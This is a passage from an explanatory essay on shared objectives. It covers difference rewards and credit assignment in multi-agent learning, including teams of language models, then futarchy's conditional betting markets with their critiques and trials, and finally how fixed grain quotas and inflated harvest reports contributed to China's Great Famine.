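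Factoredness doesn't protect individual agents. Wolpert and Tumer say that one agent's gain may reduce other agents' private utilities by any amount, as long as G rises. This hardly matters for routers. But if the bar's visitors were people who shared each night's enjoyment equally, three of them would get 0.37 each and the other seventeen would get 0.003 each. A designer who objects to that outcome has to change G to penalize it.

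### The bar experiments

In *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999) ran a larger version with 168 agents and seven nights, each worth x·exp(−x/6). Every agent kept an estimate of the reward for each night and adjusted it after each visit. It then chose a night at random, favoring those with higher estimates, and its choices became less random over time. The learning settings were the same for all three kinds of reward, and the learning curves are averages over 50 runs.

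With 168 agents, the bar is far too small for everyone. The best arrangement puts six visitors on each of six nights and the remaining 132 on the seventh, for a total of 13.24. After 2,000 weeks, typical runs looked like this:

| Reward | World reward | Attendance |
|---|---|---|
| Difference reward | 13.05 | Six nights with 6 visitors, one with 132 |
| G paid to everyone | 6.01 | Between the other two in quality |
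| Equal shares | 3.25 | Spread evenly over the week |

Agents that were all rewarded with G eventually reached the best result, but they took 6,500 weeks, more than thirty times as long as agents given the difference reward. In a second version, where only one night of the week counted towards G, they took 1,250 weeks, five times as long as agents given the difference reward. Agents given equal shares did badly in both versions and got worse as they learned. When only one night counted, equal shares made it in every agent's interest to attend that night.

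The number of agents mattered too. G worked well as a reward for small groups and less well as they grew, while the difference reward was hardly affected. Wolpert and Tumer put the learnability of the difference reward at about 11 times that of G when attendance is even. (Their formula actually gives about 23 for 168 agents and the constant of 6 used in the experiment.)

These experiments show a large gain in speed, but the bar is an easy case because the agents barely influence one another's later choices. Network routing is closer to practical use. In Wolpert and Tumer's simulations, routers with difference rewards and imperfect information achieved better total throughput than idealised conventional routers that always had the correct shortest path. Some of the networks exhibited Braess' paradox, in which adding a link slows traffic. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*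 (2011) argues that rewarding every router with G is impractical because each router would need the throughput of the entire network at every step.

### Agents that influence one another

If an agent's action changes what others do, the designer has to remove those consequences as well as the agent. Wolpert and Tumer call these consequences the agent's effect set. The designer sets everything in the effect set to a fixed value and recalculates G, even if the resulting state could never occur. This saves a great deal of modelling because the designer doesn't need to work out how events would have unfolded without the agent, but it fails badly if the effect set is wrong.

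Suppose a leader chooses night 0 or night 1, and two followers always choose the same night as the leader. G is 1 if all three go on night 1 and 0 if all three go on night 0, so the leader should choose night 1. If the designer resets all three agents to night 0 for the comparison, the leader earns 1 − 0 = 1 for choosing night 1. But if the designer resets only the leader, the comparison puts the leader on night 0 and the followers on night 1. This combination never happens, but G still has a value for it, say 2. The leader then earns 1 − 2 = −1 for choosing night 1 and 0 for choosing night 0.

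Wolpert and Tumer tested this with scores chosen to do as much damage as possible. Leaders whose effect sets left out their followers drove the system towards the worst possible result, and random effect sets did only slightly better. After 500 weeks, they applied an outside correction they call macrolearning, in which a separate program found the agents whose attendance had been most closely correlated and put them in each other's effect sets. Performance quickly rose to the best possible level. In another test, with random scores, performance dipped after the correction and then reached the best level.

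### Later work on dividing credit

Researchers now call the general problem credit assignment. The difference reward is hard to use in practice because someone has to calculate G for events that did not happen and choose the default action. Wolpert and Tumer's programme had an alternative, the aristocrat utility, which *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* describes as comparing an agent's actual action with its average one. But the average depends on the agent's current behaviour, which changes as the agent learns from the reward.

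Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, avoided this problem with a method called COMA. During training, a central neural network called a critic uses information about the whole situation to learn to predict the value of any combination of actions. For each agent, COMA takes the predicted value of the action it chose and subtracts the average over all the actions it could have chosen, with the other agents' actions held fixed. Subtracting this average does not bias the learning. After training, each agent acts on its own observations alone. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes COMA as a difference reward that uses a learned critic instead of a model of the environment.

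Foerster and colleagues tested COMA in small battles from the video game StarCraft, with each unit seeing only as far as it could shoot. In all four scenarios, COMA had the highest average win rate of the learning methods. With five marines, it won 81% of battles, compared with 71% for the next best method and 58% to 63% for agents that learned independently. In the hardest scenario, it won 47%, while a simple hand-written rule won 63%.

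*Redistributing Rewards Across Time and Agents for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that difference methods still have trouble when rewards are rare or come late. An alternative is the Shapley value, which averages an agent's contribution over all the groups it might have joined, but large systems have too many possible groups to calculate it exactly. *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assigns credit to subsets of agents as well as to individuals, to handle results that need several agents at once, like the pair stuck on Monday.

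The same problem has returned in teams of language models. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) cites a system with up to 1,500 coordinated steps, where a single reward at the end gives a weak signal about any one decision. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) notes that credit in such teams must be divided across agents as well as over time. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) keeps a shared reward for the final result but adds one for each agent's own contribution and another for how well it uses tools.

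Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, apply the difference reward almost unchanged. One model, the Thinker, writes reasoning, and a second, the Solver, gives the answer. The Thinker's reward depends on how much better that answer is than the one the Solver gives alone, so the Thinker earns no credit for problems the Solver could already solve. The Solver can't be rewarded the same way, because without the Solver there would be no answer to score.

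In the main comparison, the method beat a shared reward on a standard mathematics test for all four models, but only by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points. On a set of competition problems, three models improved by 10 to 15 points and the fourth fell by 12.5. The method also used extra computation, so the comparison somewhat favours it.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, replace one message in a team's conversation and rerun everything after it. With four reruns, their ranking of alternative messages had a correlation of 0.69 with a more thorough reference, compared with 0.29 for a learned critic. The reruns are possible because the transcript contains everything the later agents read. The method would not work for a river board, which cannot rerun last winter's flood with one wall missing.

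### Agents with different goals

In all of this work, the agents differ in what they see and do, but the designer judges them by one G. Some recent papers start with separate goals. In *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (2026), each agent has a local reward, and the method uses these rewards to improve the team's total. The paper points out that once separate rewards are added into one number, nobody can recover them from the total. This is a good reason to keep local measures even under a shared objective. But the local rewards still serve the total, and an agent has no right to defend its own reward.

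*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024) studies agents that act for different people, called principals, whose goals may conflict, but it judges the result by combining the principals' utilities into one measure. Because the agents' own utilities may have no common unit, it uses weights to pick one outcome from those where nobody can gain without someone else losing. Someone therefore still has to choose the weights, a choice Harsanyi left open, when programs act on people's behalf.

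### Errors in the world utility

Wolpert and Tumer take G as given. They write that "we as COIN designers must be able to rank all possible worldlines" before starting work, where COIN is short for "collective intelligence" and a worldline is a complete history of the system. Such a ranking is hard to produce, and a factored design doesn't correct errors in it. Each agent gains exactly when G rises, so if G is wrong, all the agents pursue the wrong goal.

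In the two-night bar, suppose the designer enters 6 instead of 3 in the formula, overestimating how many visitors the room can comfortably hold. Under this mistaken G, the best split is 10 and 10, and agents trained on the difference reward will learn it. The true value of that split is 0.71, lower than any other except putting all twenty agents on one night. Agents that chose their night by tossing a coin would average about 0.79. The mistake does more harm because the agents learn well, much as Goodhart's law would suggest.

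Separate goals would not help here, since equal shares also lead to 10–10. The system lacks a way for anyone inside it to object. The agents learn only from their rewards, which a formula calculates from attendance, so evidence that the room was unbearable does not affect them. An agent that switched nights from the 10–10 split would lose reward, even though the true total would rise slightly. A mistaken G can therefore go unchallenged even when every agent learns competently.

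The designer can respond to lock-in by revising G from outside, which gives these systems an advantage over human institutions. Programs do not form parties to defend the old objective or make investments that depend on it. Once G changes, their rewards change with it. The agents may need to start exploring again, because agents like those in the bar experiments act less and less at random over time, but the designer can arrange that. As long as someone outside keeps the power to change G, lock-in need not be a serious problem.

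Knowing when to change G is harder. Macrolearning shows that correction from outside can work, but it corrected the agents' private utilities, and G could be used to check whether the correction had worked. Someone who suspects that G itself is wrong needs other evidence, such as visitors' reports of whether they enjoyed the evening. The design therefore depends on people who can judge the results by some standard other than G and who have the right to change G.

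## Futarchy: voting on goals and betting on policies

Futarchy is a proposed form of government in which voters keep the power to change the shared objective. Their elected representatives would define and could revise a measure of national welfare. People would bet money on the effects of proposed policies, and those bets would determine which policies become law.

The economist Robin Hanson (2026), in *My Best Idea*, dates the underlying idea to a post he wrote in April 1996. His main account of it, *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (Hanson, 2007), rests on three assumptions. The first is that democracies fail largely because they don't use information that somebody has or could get. The second is that speculative markets, in which people buy and sell in the hope of profit, are the best institutions known for pooling such information. The third is that people can tell afterwards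 whether a nation has become rich and happy or poor and miserable. Hanson argued that futarchy deserves small-scale tests, but did not claim to have proved that it would work.

### How the bets choose a policy

Suppose a parliament defines a welfare index that stands at 100 today, and statisticians will measure it again in five years. A contract pays £1 for each point on the index at that time. When someone proposes abolishing a tariff, an exchange opens two markets in this contract. Trades in the first market count only if the tariff is abolished, and trades in the second count only if it is kept. The exchange cancels the trades that don't count and refunds the money.

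If the tariff goes and the index reaches 105, four traders might do as follows:

| Trader | Belief | Trade | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Index would reach 107 without the tariff | Buys at £103 in the "tariff goes" market | Gains £2 |
| Ben | Index would fall to 98 without the tariff | Sells to Ann at £103 | Loses £2 |
| Carla | Index would reach 104 with the tariff | Buys at £101 in the "tariff stays" market | Gets her money back |
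| Dev | Index would fall to 99 with the tariff | Sells to Carla at £101 | Trade cancelled |

Ann and Ben need to consider only futures in which the tariff is abolished, because otherwise their trade doesn't count. The price of £103 is therefore an estimate of the index if the tariff is abolished, and £101 is an estimate if it stays. The first is higher, so parliament abolishes the tariff, as its rule requires.

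Hanson requires a clear difference between prices in the two markets. In his example of a company deciding whether to fire its chief executive, the highest bid in one market might have to exceed the lowest asking price in the other for 90% of the final week. With buyers bidding £102.80 for the "tariff goes" contract and sellers asking £101.20 for the other, "tariff goes" would pass this test if the bid stayed higher for that long.

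The traders bet on the same measure but hold different beliefs. Ben can oppose the policy without persuading a minister or a majority, and he doesn't have to care about the index. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Hanson described democracy as a system for pooling both values and information, and said he wanted to replace only the part that pools information.

Futarchy would also deal with some cases of spurious unanimity, such as the two towns that both wanted a relief channel. If the measure were the towns' combined gain, everyone would know that the channel loses 2 points whichever way the river moves, so no trader would bet on a better result.

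### How good the forecasts are

Hanson cites findings that betting markets predicted US presidential elections better than major national polls in 451 out of 596 comparisons, and predicted Hewlett Packard's printer sales better than the company's official forecasts in six cases out of eight. Gelman (2005), in *Questions about Futarchy*, questioned the claim about polls because a poll records how people would vote today. A forecast built from polls would be a fairer comparison than the raw numbers.

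Markets can do well even when most traders are biased. In the election markets, traders tended to expect their favourite candidate to win. But the "market makers", who posted offers for others to accept, made a sixth as many errors as other traders and invested twice as much.

People have used conditional prices for decades. In 1996, prices on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small exchange for election bets, implied that several Republicans would have won more votes against Bill Clinton than the eventual nominee, Bob Dole. Marginal Revolution's *From Prediction Markets to Decision Markets and Beyond* (2026) used ordinary market prices to estimate that a Democratic candidate named Platner was reducing his party's chance of winning by about 10 percentage points. This estimate assumed that news about Platner affected the party's chances mainly by changing how likely he was to drop out. Trading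 the conditional contracts directly would make this assumption unnecessary, but a deeper problem would remain.

### Correlation in the prices

Suppose welfare is 110 in a boom and 90 in a slump, and the two are equally likely. A policy, such as building an expensive monument, lowers welfare by 2 points in either case. The decision-makers know more than the traders about which is coming. They adopt the policy with probability 0.8 if a boom is coming and 0.2 if a slump is coming.

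| Decision | Chance of a boom, given the decision | Welfare in a boom | Welfare in a slump | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted | 0.8 | 108 | 88 | 0.8 × 108 + 0.2 × 88 = 104 |
| Not adopted | 0.2 | 110 | 90 | 0.2 × 110 + 0.8 × 90 = 94 |

The policy does 2 points of harm, but the prices make it look 10 points better than doing nothing. This is because adoption signals a stronger economy, worth 12 points more. The traders have not made a mistake, because anyone who ignored that signal and sold the adoption contract at 98, the average welfare with the policy across booms and slumps, would lose 6 on average whenever the policy was adopted.

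A much weaker correlation could still mislead. If the decision-makers adopted the policy 55% of the time in booms and 45% of the time in slumps, the two prices would be equal, and with any stronger correlation they would favour the policy. The same error can make a helpful policy look harmful. If a stimulus adds 2 points, but governments adopt it with probability 0.8 in slumps and 0.2 in booms, the prices would be 96 if it is adopted and 106 if it is not.

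The bias depends on how uncertain traders are. If they were 90% sure of a boom, the monument's apparent advantage would fall from 10 points to about 3.6. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, an essay with a similar model, concludes that conditional prices are least reliable when knowledge is scattered and people most need a market to pool it. The bias also matters more for policies with small effects, and most policies affect national welfare less than a recession does.

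*Prediction Markets are Confounded* made the objection in 2015 with an example in which the same event in North Korea affected both who won a US election and whether the country suffered a nuclear attack. The problem is that correlation does not imply causation. Dynomight points out in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that people with high vitamin D levels are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. Randomised trials suggest that the vitamin itself does little.

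### The 2025 exchange

Dynomight, a pseudonymous blogger, argued in 2025 that the problem remains even when prices alone determine the decision. Suppose an exchange lists a contract on each of two coins. It will flip the coin with the higher contract price, pay $1 per contract if that coin lands heads, and cancel trades on the other coin. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, and there is a 59% chance that it always lands heads.

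Coin A is slightly better, but a contract on B can be worth more. If traders discover that B always lands heads, they will bid up the contract's price and its owners will collect $1. If they discover that B always lands tails, the contract's price will collapse and its owners will get their money back.

Bolton Bailey turned this into an experiment in which the organiser revealed the truth about coin B 24 hours before the markets closed. Traders bid B far above A before the announcement, but by the close the prices reflected the coins' real chances. Dynomight then described a version in which the markets might close on any day, whether or not the truth had been announced, so B could still be overpriced at the end.

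In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agreed that prices in both cases would be misleading. He blamed new information that arrives after traders set prices but before anyone decides, a problem he had discussed in a 1999 talk. He proposed that people who know what the decision-makers know be free to trade, and that organisers announce the decision time shortly beforehand. If nobody knows when the decision will come, the exchange can open a new market before each possible date, with "wait" as one of the options.

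This works in the boom and slump example. If insiders' trading reveals that a boom is coming, the prices become 108 with the policy and 110 without it. If it reveals a slump, they become 88 and 90. The policy loses by 2 points either way. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson also calls the problem rare overall. He sketches how it varies with the correlation between a company's value under its current chief executive and under a new one. But he uses hypothetical distributions, which can't establish how often the problem arises in real governments.

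Dynomight proved a more general limit. If the exchange cancels all trades when the final price is below some level, payments depend only on what happens when the price is above it. Two people who agree about those cases but disagree about the rest will make the same bids, even though they have different estimates of the policy's overall effect, and no payment formula can make their bids differ.

This does not prove that the market will choose the wrong policy. A commenter on Dynomight's article objected that people overpay for an unpromising option only while they expect to get their money back. Once their bids make the option likely to win, they risk a loss and have a reason to sell. On this view, prices for unlikely options are unreliable, but the winner may still be the best choice. The objection seems strong when traders are the main source of information, and weaker if important news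 can still arrive before the market closes.

*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that the market can produce a misleading correlation even without an outside decision-maker. In its main example, someone proposes a half-billion-dollar bronze bull for Times Square. Suppose traders think a market would approve such a waste only in good times. Anyone with good news about the economy then bids for the approval contract, which makes approval more likely in good times and confirms the belief.

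If prices already reflected everything traders knew, traders would learn nothing new about the economy from approval, and the bull would be rejected. But real prices never reflect everything, and in the example above even a weak correlation is enough to hide a 2-point loss. Hanson's timing rules should therefore reduce the bias, but perhaps not enough for policies with small effects.

### Random decisions

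Random choice is the standard way to separate cause from correlation. If a coin toss always decided whether to adopt the harmful policy, the prices would be 98 with it and 100 without it, but the government would be ignoring its own markets. If the government tossed a coin in only 5% of cases, the policy's apparent advantage would fall from 10 points to 9.4. The prices would show that the policy was harmful only if a coin toss decided more than five cases out of six.

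The exchange could instead cancel all trades unless the decision was made by coin flip. Even if only 1% of decisions were made this way, the prices should be 98 and 100. But in the other 99% of cases, traders' money would be tied up with no chance of profit.

Adopting bad policies at random is harmful, so Hanson suggests that the government instead randomly reject about 5% of the policies it was going to accept. In the example, this alone raises the price for non-adoption only from 94 to about 94.6, because most non-adoptions still happen in slumps. A reader asked Hanson whether the market would have to count only the random rejections, and the arithmetic suggests it would. The government had been about to accept these policies, so 80% of random rejections happen in booms, and a contract that counts only these rejections would be worth 106. The adoption price is 104, which correctly shows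 that adoption loses 2 points.

### Manipulation, thin markets and long delays

A company that would profit from a policy could buy adoption contracts to push up the price. Hanson answers in *Futarchy* that other traders can profit by correcting a distorted price. In his chief executive scenario, insiders would also have to trade under their own names, so that others could take their motives into account.

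The reply is weaker when the exchange is likely to cancel the trades. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* describes two firms competing for a government contract. A coin decides 1% of the time, and the trades count only in those cases. Otherwise, officials choose the firm with the higher price 80% of the time. If the worse firm keeps its price higher, it wins the contract through the officials in 79% of cases and risks its trading money in only 0.5%. It could risk about 160 times the contract's value and still break even.

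That calculation assumes that honest traders won't tie up their money for such a small chance of profit. An exchange could lower their costs by running a thousand markets, announcing that only one, chosen at random, will count, and letting traders use the same money in all of them. This would remove much of the manipulator's advantage, though it would not make the manipulator's own bets more expensive.

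Markets seem to need less trading than one might expect to pool information well. Hanson cites laboratory markets that did so with four traders, $4 and four minutes. But traders in other experiments had no reason to reveal what they knew when the information was complex and the exchange offered too few kinds of contract. Adding related contracts usually helped. A national government would need new markets for every proposal, and Hanson suggests that it might charge a fee to limit the number.

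Long delays are a harder problem. National welfare can take decades to respond to a policy, and Hanson accepts that risk and delay discourage traders from correcting errors in long-term prices. Traders may be able to sell before the final measurement, and he would pay them in index fund shares so that their money earns a return while they wait. He also argues that other institutions do no better, since neither universities nor newspapers consistently warned about the dotcom bubble. The comparison is fair, but laboratory markets lasting minutes provide little evidence about bets lasting decades.

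### Trials in organisations

In the mid-2000s, Ford ran conditional markets on whether car features would interest customers if the company tested them. Features whose price fell below its starting level never reached the required level of interest, but traders still paid too much for them. Ford later said that it had not shown some of the features to customers and might have cancelled those markets. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* treats the overpricing as circumstantial evidence of the correlation problem, since traders may have taken a decision to test a feature as a sign that it had merit. Traders may instead have expected refunds on bad features and seen no point in betting against them.

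MetaDAO, an organisation that runs on the Solana blockchain, has used futarchy to decide on its own proposals. Traders buy and sell two versions of its token, one that counts only if a proposal passes and one that counts only if it fails. The proposal passes if the first version's price is sufficiently higher. Token prices are available immediately, so nobody has to wait years for an official statistic. But the market doesn't show what the token would have been worth after the opposite decision, so it's impossible to tell from past decisions how many were right. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* argues that in markets of this kind a proposer can raise the "pass" price without creating matching value. The defences require human reviewers, who then hold decision-making power that the market was supposed to replace.

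Optimism, a blockchain organisation that awards grants to software projects, ran a more informative trial in 2025. Forecasters and its usual Grants Council each chose five projects from the same list of 22 to receive 100,000 OP tokens apiece. The goal was an increase over 84 days in "total value locked", the dollar value of the assets that users deposit in a project. Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* reports that 430 forecasters made 5,898 trades, after the organisers removed 4,122 suspected bots.

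| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Projects that both methods chose | 2 of 5 |
| Difference in growth between the two groups | About $32.5 million in favour of the forecasters |
| Extremes among the chosen projects | Forecasters picked the two best and the single worst |
| Forecast growth of the forecasters' five projects | About $239 million |
| Actual growth, according to a reply under the report | About $31 million |

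The forecasters' lead came mainly from one project, Balancer & Beets, which the council had placed sixth, one point short of its top five. Each side chose only three projects that the other did not, so the result is weak evidence that either method picks better projects. Council members complained that they had received a list of names without the plans they normally examine. The organisers replied that they had advised the council to follow its usual process.

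The forecasts were far too high, perhaps because the traders risked only play money. According to Optimism's *Announcing Forecaster Rewards* (2025), the organisers based 75% of the score for rewards on percentage profit, which may have encouraged gambling. Forecasters ranked Rocket Pool first, and the council ranked it second. Forecasters expected it to gain $59 million, but its gain stayed at zero, apparently because people misunderstood which deposits the measure counted.

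The trial also left out half of Hanson's decision rule. Forecasters estimated how much each project would grow if it received a grant, and the organisers ranked the projects by that number but did not subtract the growth expected without a grant. A project certain to grow by $40 million with or without a grant would therefore rank above one that would grow by $20 million with a grant and not at all without it. Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* accordingly treats the effect of the grants as a separate question.

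Total value locked was a poor proxy too. Critics on the council's side wrote in *Season 8 Council and Board Mandate Guidance* that most of the change in total value locked came from movements in token prices, not from new deposits. They also said the council had marked down Beets for using its tokens inefficiently. If so, the forecasters and the council were pursuing partly different goals, so better forecasts would not have made them agree.

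Optimism planned to learn from a similar trial by Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange, that would use a different question and would not use play money. *Resolving the Filecoin RetroPGF Round 2 Prediction Markets* describes another experiment, in which traders bet on which projects would receive the most and the least money in a funding round. The final allocation settled the bets, so they tested how well traders could predict a decision but not whether the decision was good.

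In April 2026, Hanson wrote that trials of futarchy had started only in the last few years because most organisations' decisions are too political. No trial has yet come close to testing it in a national government with a measure of general welfare.

### Choosing the measure

Hanson calls his proposed measure GDP+. A simple version would take the square root of national income each year and average the results over the indefinite future, with less weight on later years. A fuller version would take the square root separately for each social group and add the results. If two groups have incomes of 100 and 400, the score is 10 + 20 = 30. Incomes of 121 and 361 also score 30, although total income is lower. A gain of 21 for the poorer group therefore offsets a loss of 39 for the richer one. Elected representatives would choose the weights that Harsanyi's theorem leaves open.

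Representatives could add health, leisure, the environment or happiness to the measure. They could also count foreigners, and Hanson gives the example of a 10% weight for any person anywhere. He accepts that GDP leaves out a great deal, but replies that economists already recommend policies because they raise GDP. If a statistical study is a good enough reason to adopt such a policy, he argues, a market estimate should be too. This argument is persuasive for advice, which a minister can overrule when it ignores something important, but less so for a rule that turns the estimate directly into law.

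Futarchy suits decisions where people agree on the goal but disagree about how to reach it. Hanson's example is a central bank. Most people want steady growth, low inflation and low unemployment, and experts argue mainly about interest rates. Markets could estimate a score for the next forty quarters if the bank raised rates, lowered them or left them unchanged. On many other issues, such as immigration, people also disagree about the goal.

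The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, presents a more radical design called predictocracy, in which markets would also decide questions of value. Somebody would later have to judge which bets on values had won, so the choice of goal would pass to whoever made that judgement.

### Dogma about means and about ends

Futarchy protects well against dogma about policies that look likely to pass. A junior official who knows that a popular programme will fail can bet against it anonymously, and enough money bet that way will stop the programme. Most governments offer such an official little reward for speaking up and some risk of punishment.

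The protection is weaker for policies that never pass. Suppose nearly all traders wrongly believe that abolishing the tariff would ruin the country. The "tariff goes" price stays low, parliament keeps the tariff, and the exchange cancels every bet on abolition. These traders lose nothing, and Ann, who is right, gains nothing unless she can persuade others or has enough money to push the price up. A false belief about an untried policy could therefore last a long time. Adopting some rejected policies at random would test such beliefs, but Hanson considers that expensive.

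Traders cannot usefully bet against the measure of welfare. If GDP+ leaves out friendship, a trader who foresees that a policy will make people richer and lonelier does best by betting for it. Better forecasts would then make people lonelier sooner, much as capable learning agents did more damage under a mistaken world utility. Futarchy also sharply separates values from beliefs, which is hard to do in practice. Whether longer working hours make people happier is a question of fact, but if the measure counts income and not happiness, traders have no reason to answer it.

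Voters under futarchy can still criticise the measure and elect people to change it, but their power to object to a particular policy is less direct. At present, a voter who hates a new motorway can support a party that promises to cancel it. Under futarchy, she would need to get the loss of countryside into the national formula, where its weight would affect every other policy too. Hanson has also suggested that the democratic part of the system might reasonably be slower and less expert than today's, because values change more slowly than beliefs. In later work he has considered giving such markets a long-term "sacred" goal, which would be even harder to question.

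Long-term bets could add to the resistance, because some people holding contracts that pay out in twenty years would lose money if parliament changed the index. Parliament could avoid this by continuing to calculate the old index for existing contracts and using the new one only for new policies. Statisticians would then have to maintain several definitions of welfare for decades, but voters could change the goal without causing losses for people who had bet on the old one.

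## China: one production target, then local policy experiments

Futarchy would use market prices to guide one decision for a whole nation. The economist Friedrich Hayek instead valued prices because they let people make their own decisions without knowing much about the rest of the economy. China's history is relevant to his argument because the same ruling party has tried two approaches. Between 1958 and 1961, it pushed the whole countryside towards higher output targets, and the deadliest famine on record followed. Since the late 1970s, it has often let a few localities try a policy before deciding whether to extend it nationwide.

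### Hayek's argument and Lange's reply

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that no planner can simply calculate the best plan. That would require knowing every resource, every technique and everyone's preferences, and much of what matters is knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". A foreman knows that a machine is standing idle, and a shipper knows which vessel is about to leave half empty. Hayek accepted that a panel of experts might be the best judge of scientific questions, but local knowledge changes daily, and statistics leave much of it out. To produce a total, a statistician has to lump together things that differ in place and quality, so a planner who reads that a county holds 5,000 tonnes of grain can't tell from the figure that half of it is damp.

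Hayek therefore wanted to leave decisions to the "man on the spot". This person still needs some information about the wider economy, and Hayek thought prices provide it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers use less tin without needing to know why.

The Polish economist Oskar Lange had already answered an earlier version of this argument. Econlib's *Oskar Ryszard Lange* describes his proposal of 1936 and 1937, in which the government would own major industries and a central planning board would set prices. The board could begin with any prices. If factories asked for 120 tonnes of steel at the current price and steelworks offered 90, the board would raise the price. If steel piled up unsold, the board would lower the price. It would not need to know why anyone wanted steel. Lange thought the board might find the right prices faster than a market, because it could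 see the whole economy.

Lange conceded that planners need prices, as Hayek noted, but they still disagreed about whether a board could adjust them quickly and finely enough. Steel varies by grade and location, so a board that sets one price for all of it each quarter loses the detail that Hayek cared about. Faster computers would help with the arithmetic but would not make a manager report an idle machine. No country has adopted Lange's scheme, so nobody knows how well it would have worked. In the 1950s, China's planners set quantities of grain and banned the markets that might have revealed a shortage.

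### Targets and reports in the Great Leap Forward

In November 1957, Mao Zedong declared that China would overtake Britain within fifteen years. The Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, was his campaign to do so by hugely increasing farm and factory output. About four-fifths of the population worked in agriculture, by then on collective farms. The state banned private stores of grain and stopped peasants from moving away. After each autumn harvest, it took a quota of grain to feed the cities, pay for imported machinery and build up reserves. Villagers ate what was left in communal kitchens.

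Officials competed to report record harvests. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) traces the contest to a commune in Henan province that claimed a wheat yield equal to about 15 tonnes per hectare in June 1958. By September, officials in Guangdong were claiming about 450 tonnes of rice per hectare, more than sixty times what Chinese farmers average today. All 22 provinces in the paper's data overstated their harvests, from 13% in Jilin to 308% in Shandong. Output reports had become a test of loyalty and no longer measured output reliably, as Goodhart's law predicts.

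Mao and his colleagues knew the harvest reports were exaggerated, but not by how much. In November 1958, the vice premier responsible for agriculture allowed for exaggeration and estimated the harvest at 425 million tonnes, or 375 million at worst. A later recalculation put it at 200 million. The leaders worried about what to do with the surplus they thought they had. The area sown with grain fell by about a tenth in 1959, after Mao suggested resting some of the land, and millions of farm workers moved to steelmaking and other industry. Li and Yang (2005), in *The Great Leap Forward*, attribute the collapse in output to a systemic failure of central planning, whereas the government had blamed the weather.

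The inflated reports also raised the quotas. According to *The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025), officials had to hand over 80% to 90% of any surplus. Suppose a county harvests 1,000 tonnes, needs 800 for food and seed, and must hand over 90% of the surplus. If its officials report the true harvest, the quota is 180 tonnes and 820 remain. If they report 1,300 tonnes, the apparent surplus is 500, the quota is 450 and only 550 remain. Officials who could not find the missing grain accused farmers of hiding it, searched their homes and cut their rations.

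Estimates of famine deaths between 1959 and 1961 range from 16.5 million to 45 million. The range is wide partly because historians must reconstruct the deaths from incomplete records and estimate how many people would have died without the famine.

### How fixed quotas turned a poor harvest into famine

A fall in output does not fully explain the deaths. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) estimates that after the state took its share of the 1959 harvest, the countryside still had about 2,330 calories per person per day. It estimates that people needed 1,871 for heavy work and healthy child development, and 804 to stay alive. If these figures are right, many people starved because the food was in the wrong places.

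Meng and colleagues also found that death rates during the famine were higher in provinces that produced more grain per person. They attribute this to how the state set quotas. Planners fixed each region's quota in advance from past harvests, often two or more years old, and took a larger share from productive regions. When a harvest failed, planners did not easily adjust the quotas.

A simplified example in the paper has two farming regions and a city, each of which needs 100 tonnes of grain. One year in five, harvests fall by 20%. The government sets quotas that would give all three places about 134 tonnes on average.

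| Region | Normal harvest | Quota | Left in a normal year | Poor harvest | Left in a poor year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 250 | 106 | 144 | 200 | 94 |
| B | 170 | 29 | 141 | 136 | 107 |

In a poor year, the country produces 336 tonnes of grain, enough to give each place 112. But people in region A, which has the best farmland, go hungry because their harvest falls by the same percentage as the others, which is a larger loss in tonnes, and their quota stays the same.

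To test this explanation, Meng and colleagues compared 19 provinces. For each year from 1954 to 1964, they estimated the harvest planners would have expected from earlier output and growth, then subtracted the actual harvest. Death rates were higher where this gap was larger. They calculate that the quota system accounts for 32% to 43% of the famine's excess deaths, depending on whether the model allows for political zeal and for differences between years. The model would predict almost no excess deaths if every province had faced the same average gap, so the deaths it attributes to the quota system depend on the gap being larger in some provinces than in others.

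This is strong evidence that quotas mattered, but the exact share is less certain. The sample leaves out Sichuan and Guizhou, which Fan and colleagues list among the worst-hit provinces, although Meng and colleagues calculate that it covers 87% of famine deaths. The estimate of available food is also disputable. County records from He and Wu show average grain per person below 165 kilograms a year during the famine, which is about 1,620 calories a day at Meng and colleagues' conversion rate. That is twice the survival level Meng and colleagues use, but no longer enough for heavy work. On those figures, a general shortage would explain more of the hunger.

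The rigid quotas were meant to discourage local officials from understating harvests, which they had often done before the Leap to keep grain for their villages or themselves. If quotas followed current reports, officials would have even more reason to understate them. A fixed quota removes that incentive but makes the region bear all the risk of a bad year.

### Why correction came so late

Fan and colleagues dispute that the quota system was inherently rigid. When floods ruined harvests in 1954, the government cut Hubei province's quota from 1.95 million to 1.5 million tonnes and sent it grain. Across provinces, quotas moved with harvests in every year from 1954 to 1962 except 1959 and 1960, the two worst years of the famine. They conclude that the central government did not adjust quotas in those two years because it did not know how bad the harvests were.

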